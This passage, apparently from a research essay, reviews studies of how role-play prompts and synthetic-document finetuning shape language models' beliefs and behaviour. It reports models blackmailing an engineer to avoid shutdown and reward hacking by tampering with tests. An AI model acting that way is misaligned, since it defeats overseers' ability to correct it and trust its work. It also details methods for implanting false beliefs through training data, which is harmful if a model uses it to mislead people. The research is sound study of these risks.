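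In one experiment, Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each political question, to test whether models were responding to those passages. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83 to 90 per cent of cases. They attributed the shifts to the broader framing of the texts. A model that had adopted the author's whole outlook would also change its answers without the blacked-out sentences. But when Grok 4 read only the most relevant sentences, it changed its answer almost as often, in 77 to 90 per cent of cases. Either part of the text was apparently enough to change the answer, so the experiment can't distinguish a new persona from ordinary persuasion.

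### Gemini told that it is Qwen

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When they later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, Gemini generally still identified itself as Qwen.

The same request usually worked when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". It also worked after elaborate scenarios, such as one casting the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House. In that scene, Gemini had written stage directions about snapping to attention, which suggests that it treated the scenario as fiction.

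Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt "You are Qwen" changed what Gemini believed about its identity. They doubt that Gemini was only following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction and didn't have the same effect. But Gemini could follow both prompts and still respond differently when the user says that the pretending is over, because this ends an instruction to pretend but doesn't apply to "You are Qwen", which involves no pretence.

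Ordinary belief updating explains this at least as well. Developers often tell a model its name in the system prompt, so that is a sensible place to learn it. Most of the Google models the researchers asked, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated such prompts as much more plausible than the elaborate scenarios. Extensive questioning and convincing evidence could bring Gemini back to its usual identity, as one would expect if the new identity were a belief.

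A better test would withdraw the evidence, for example with a new system message saying that the earlier one named the wrong model. If Gemini had simply taken the prompt as evidence of which model it was, it should go back to calling itself Gemini.

### What remains when the role ends

None of these studies measures truth scores before, during and after a role that the user clearly ends. Lampinen and colleagues come closest, by adding one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted reply criticises the earlier ones for reinforcing misleading ideas. The margin for the chakra questions then moved considerably back towards the correct answers but did not become positive.

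This could be a leak, since the chakra claims still affected the probe's readings after the model had disowned them. But the user never said a role had ended, and the model may have taken on a new role as a critic. The margin for general facts also fell after the extra exchange, although the model still answered about 95 per cent of those questions correctly. So some of what the probe detected was probably a broader disturbance.

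The other studies leave the question open. Smith and colleagues ended the role but looked only at what Gemini said about itself. Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately and did not test how long they lasted. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt in place when they tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models. Removing the prompt would not fully end the role in those models, because training had changed their weights.

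An experimenter could easily adapt the tour guide test to the chakra conversation. The user would say that it had been a game and ask the model to return to its usual Assistant character. To check whether the model was still playing the role, the experimenter would score a claim that nobody had mentioned but a believer in chakras might accept, such as that crystals cure illness. In a control version, the user would change the subject to the weather without ending the game, which would show how much the scores recover just because the subject has changed.

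The experimenter should also ask an earnest question that doesn't mention chakras, such as what a friend with sudden chest pain should do. If the model's answer is to balance the friend's energy, the role is still affecting its answers, even if it answers direct questions about chakras correctly.

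## Whether training on fiction and false documents creates beliefs

Unlike role-play in a conversation, training changes a model's weights, and the change persists in later conversations. Training text includes novels, satire and lists of popular myths. If a model learned to treat their content as fact, fiction and falsehoods would have entered its beliefs, and a user could not remove them by ending a role-play.

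### How training can lose a label

Suppose a training text opens with a notice that everything below is false, then gives 450°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake (it is really about 350°F). Training on this text could make the model more likely to predict "450" only after such a notice, or in every context. Either change would improve its predictions on the text, and nothing in the text penalises the model for predicting "450" where there is no notice.

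A toy calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Let the model's log-odds for the false figure be b without the notice and b + c with it, where c starts at 0. Training on labelled text raises b and c equally, because each affects the prediction equally. If training stops when the model gives the false figure a probability of 90 per cent after the notice (b + c = 2.2), these are its probabilities without the notice:

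| Starting value of b | Before training | After training on labelled text |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a plausible falsehood) | 27% | 65% |
| −4 | 2% | 29% |
| −8 (an absurd one) | 0.03% | 5% |

Without a label in the training text, all three would have reached 90 per cent. So the label gives some protection, especially against claims the model was already sure were false. Adding ordinary text with the correct figure would lower b again. Real networks may not divide the change equally, but the example shows that a label's effect can fade even if the model fully registers the label while reading.

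### Implanting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how deeply synthetic document finetuning can make a model believe a falsehood. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. Another model then comes up with kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbook chapters and news articles, and writes and revises them. For each of 24 claims, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

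They sorted the claims by plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training text ended, so nothing in that text contradicted them. Others were altered versions of recent events covered in the text, or technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

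To see whether the model used a claim without being asked about it, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model. In one test, they told the model in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

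Most of the implanted claims passed these tests, except for some of the egregious ones. Models that had only read the claim in a persuasive system prompt used it in tasks about as readily, but often gave it up when challenged. Longer reasoning did little to make models reject the claims. When the researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, it rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning. Across models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones.

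Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same when the claim was only in the prompt, where the model's belief was shallow, so this result alone doesn't show that the model deeply believes a claim. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to find any direction in the activations that separated the false facts from true ones, then tested the probes on subjects left out of their training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events later than the training text and three of the five about earlier events.

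The stricter probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some of the other implanted facts a little like suppositions. The synthetic documents may also express surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected this.

The egregious claims were brittle. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The training had apparently added a new answer without removing the old one. How probable the original model found a false claim predicted how well the claim took hold, accounting for nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. This makes sense because much other text bears on basic knowledge. A model that has learned about orbits and tides can work out the inverse square law in many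 ways, but it probably has only a few ways to work out the result of one vote in Kansas.

These implanted states behave like beliefs in most respects, but the way models acquire them is less like forming a belief. In one comparison, the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and this made no difference to how firmly the model held the claim. Consistency with the invented world and direct repetition of the claim mattered far more. By contrast, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models gave more weight to reliable sources when they read a claim in a conversation.

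### Training on text labelled false

Slocum and colleagues also put warnings in the training text and removed them before testing the model. This is the most direct evidence on whether a label survives:

| Label in the training text | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document calling it synthetic and false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| The same, with a list of what is false | Lower for egregious claims only |
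| A note that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A warning of falsehood in training chats | Lower for egregious claims only |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend the claim is true | None for egregious claims, otherwise only partly lower |
| An instruction in the system prompt of training chats to pretend the claim is true | No belief in any kind of claim |

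When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and recognised that they were false. It could still believe the claim after training. This result resembles the toy calculation, in which labels work best for absurd claims, although the calculation overstates how much they help with plausible ones. A warning at the top of a long document may influence a word far below it less than the nearby words do.

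Pretending in a chat works much better, and Slocum and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction makes the model take on a role. On their account, the role absorbs the training while the model's ordinary, truthful character stays the same. A simpler explanation follows from the toy calculation. The system prompt describes the false world in full and tells the model to go along with it, so the model may already give the false answers before any training. If b + c is already 2.2, training has nothing left to change. One could decide between these explanations by measuring the probability the model assigns to the training text in each format before training. If belief after training depends only on this probability, the role explanation is unnecessary.

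The learning rate, which sets how far each step of training moves the weights, also affects whether a model's belief in a fact depends on its label. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, and before each document they put its fact inside a tag. They wanted the model to believe a fact only when it was in the tag. With the false fact in the tag, the model believed it equally at all three learning rates they tried. With no tag, belief stayed at the level measured before this training at the lowest rate, but at twice and four times that rate the model believed the false facts anyway.

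This tag presents its content as fact rather than labelling it as fiction, but the result suggests that gentler training can keep content tied to its frame. The training was also meant to break down the separation between what the prompt states and what the model knows. After training on 100 facts, the model presented other false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge 65 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, and after training on 10,000 it did so 86 per cent of the time. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also largely disappeared from the readings of its activations. A model that starts out separating what the prompt states from what it knows can therefore learn to treat whatever appears in a certain place as its own knowledge.

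Ordinary implanting may also confuse models about more than the implanted falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented Ondari River, were real or fictional. Models with a single implanted falsehood became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained with tags kept most of that ability.

People also pick up some false beliefs from fiction, but they don't read thousands of stories that repeat the same false claim. Slocum and colleagues found that a model usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it. A novel that mentions once that cakes bake at 450°F is much less likely to create that belief, at least if other texts give the right temperature.

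### What novels contribute

Removing fiction from the training text would prevent a model from picking up beliefs from it, but would also remove the other things a model learns from fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

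On new Wikipedia articles, the version without novels correctly predicted 65 per cent of missing words, against 63 per cent for the version with novels, as expected since it was trained on more Wikipedia text. But the version with novels did better on a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "would", "know" and "want". On new novels, it correctly predicted 66 per cent of missing words, against 54 per cent for the version without novels.

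Roland and So then looked for the passages in new novels where training on fiction had helped most. All 50 they selected had more than one character, and the characters were usually working out what someone else intended. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees her visitor clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue.

BERT is small and old by current standards, and better guesses at the word "want" don't show that a model understands wanting. Still, the results fit the idea that novels give a model much of its practice in tracking what different people know and want. A model needs that skill to keep Mary's belief about the bridge separate from the facts. So fiction may help a model keep attitudes such as belief and desire separate, even if the model also picks up some false claims from it.

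### Stories about AI and how a model behaves

A model can also learn from fiction how a character such as an AI assistant acts. In invented scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training. They think that when the training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts the way AIs in science fiction tend to. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

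If stories contributed to the problem, different stories might reduce it. The researchers generated openly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on some generic chats, significantly reduced misconduct. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

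The stories also explained why the character acted as it did, which may be part of why they worked. In separate experiments, training on conversations in which an AI turned down similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in those conversations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised a user on their own dilemma worked equally well with about a tenth of the text.

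A model can learn from stories without believing them, just as a reader can learn from a novel how a good nurse talks to a frightened patient without thinking that the nurse exists. One could check whether the model has also picked up a false belief by asking it whether the events in the stories took place.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested good and bad examples together by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In two of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. The documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not the other. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training:

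| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on the others, even though there were nearly 2,800 documents for each covered question. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text, although other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in bad choices. The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training. When told in the system prompt to be helpful,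 honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* objects that models may recognise such documents as fabricated, since nothing else in the training text refers to them, and may learn from them differently. The results on implanted facts so far suggest otherwise. The original Llama model rated most of Slocum and colleagues' documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a post explaining the technique made no difference. A more capable model might respond differently.

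### Beliefs, desires or a persona

A model that behaves better after reading such stories could have acquired a belief that AIs generally behave well, a desire to behave well, or a different persona. The experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* comes closest to starting with a belief. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. The researchers trained models on documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it, but contained no examples of it.

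In the largest model tested, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7 per cent before training on the documents, 9.1 per cent after training on the first kind and 3.5 per cent after training on the second. The effect wasn't universal, and the results are preliminary. Realistic post-training removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with tests, and only weak signs of the other effects remained.

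Predicting a behaviour can be enough to make a model produce it, as with the airline's assistant that avoids mentioning a rival, whereas a person who reads that people like her cheat is at most tempted to do the same. If a model starts cheating after training on documents that say models like it cheat, this is therefore poor evidence that it has acquired a desire to cheat.

Some results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn about a particular persona, not just about AIs in general. The name in the prompt mattered for Claude Sonnet 4, but it should hardly matter if the model had only learned how AIs in general behave. Models trained on documents about the constitution also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude is like without fully speaking as Claude.

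The improvements also lasted through further training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. We might expect a desire to persist like this, but a persona could too.

The format of the training text may determine whether a model learns about the world or about its own character. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught facts about the constitution better than chats did. They suspect that when a chat shows the assistant stating something new, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up. Slocum and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found that chats implanted false claims less well than documents did when they trained only on the assistant's replies, as is standard, but equally well when they also trained on the user's messages.

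If a false statement in the assistant's voice partly teaches the model what kind of speaker the assistant is, it could affect more than one belief. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. Its training answers state false outcomes as plainly as everyday facts, and a control set states true outcomes the same way. A change in the assistant's character would explain the misalignment, as it may explain emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice. One test would be to train the model on the same falsehoods in documents by other writers. If the explanation is right, the model should come to believe them without becoming less honest.
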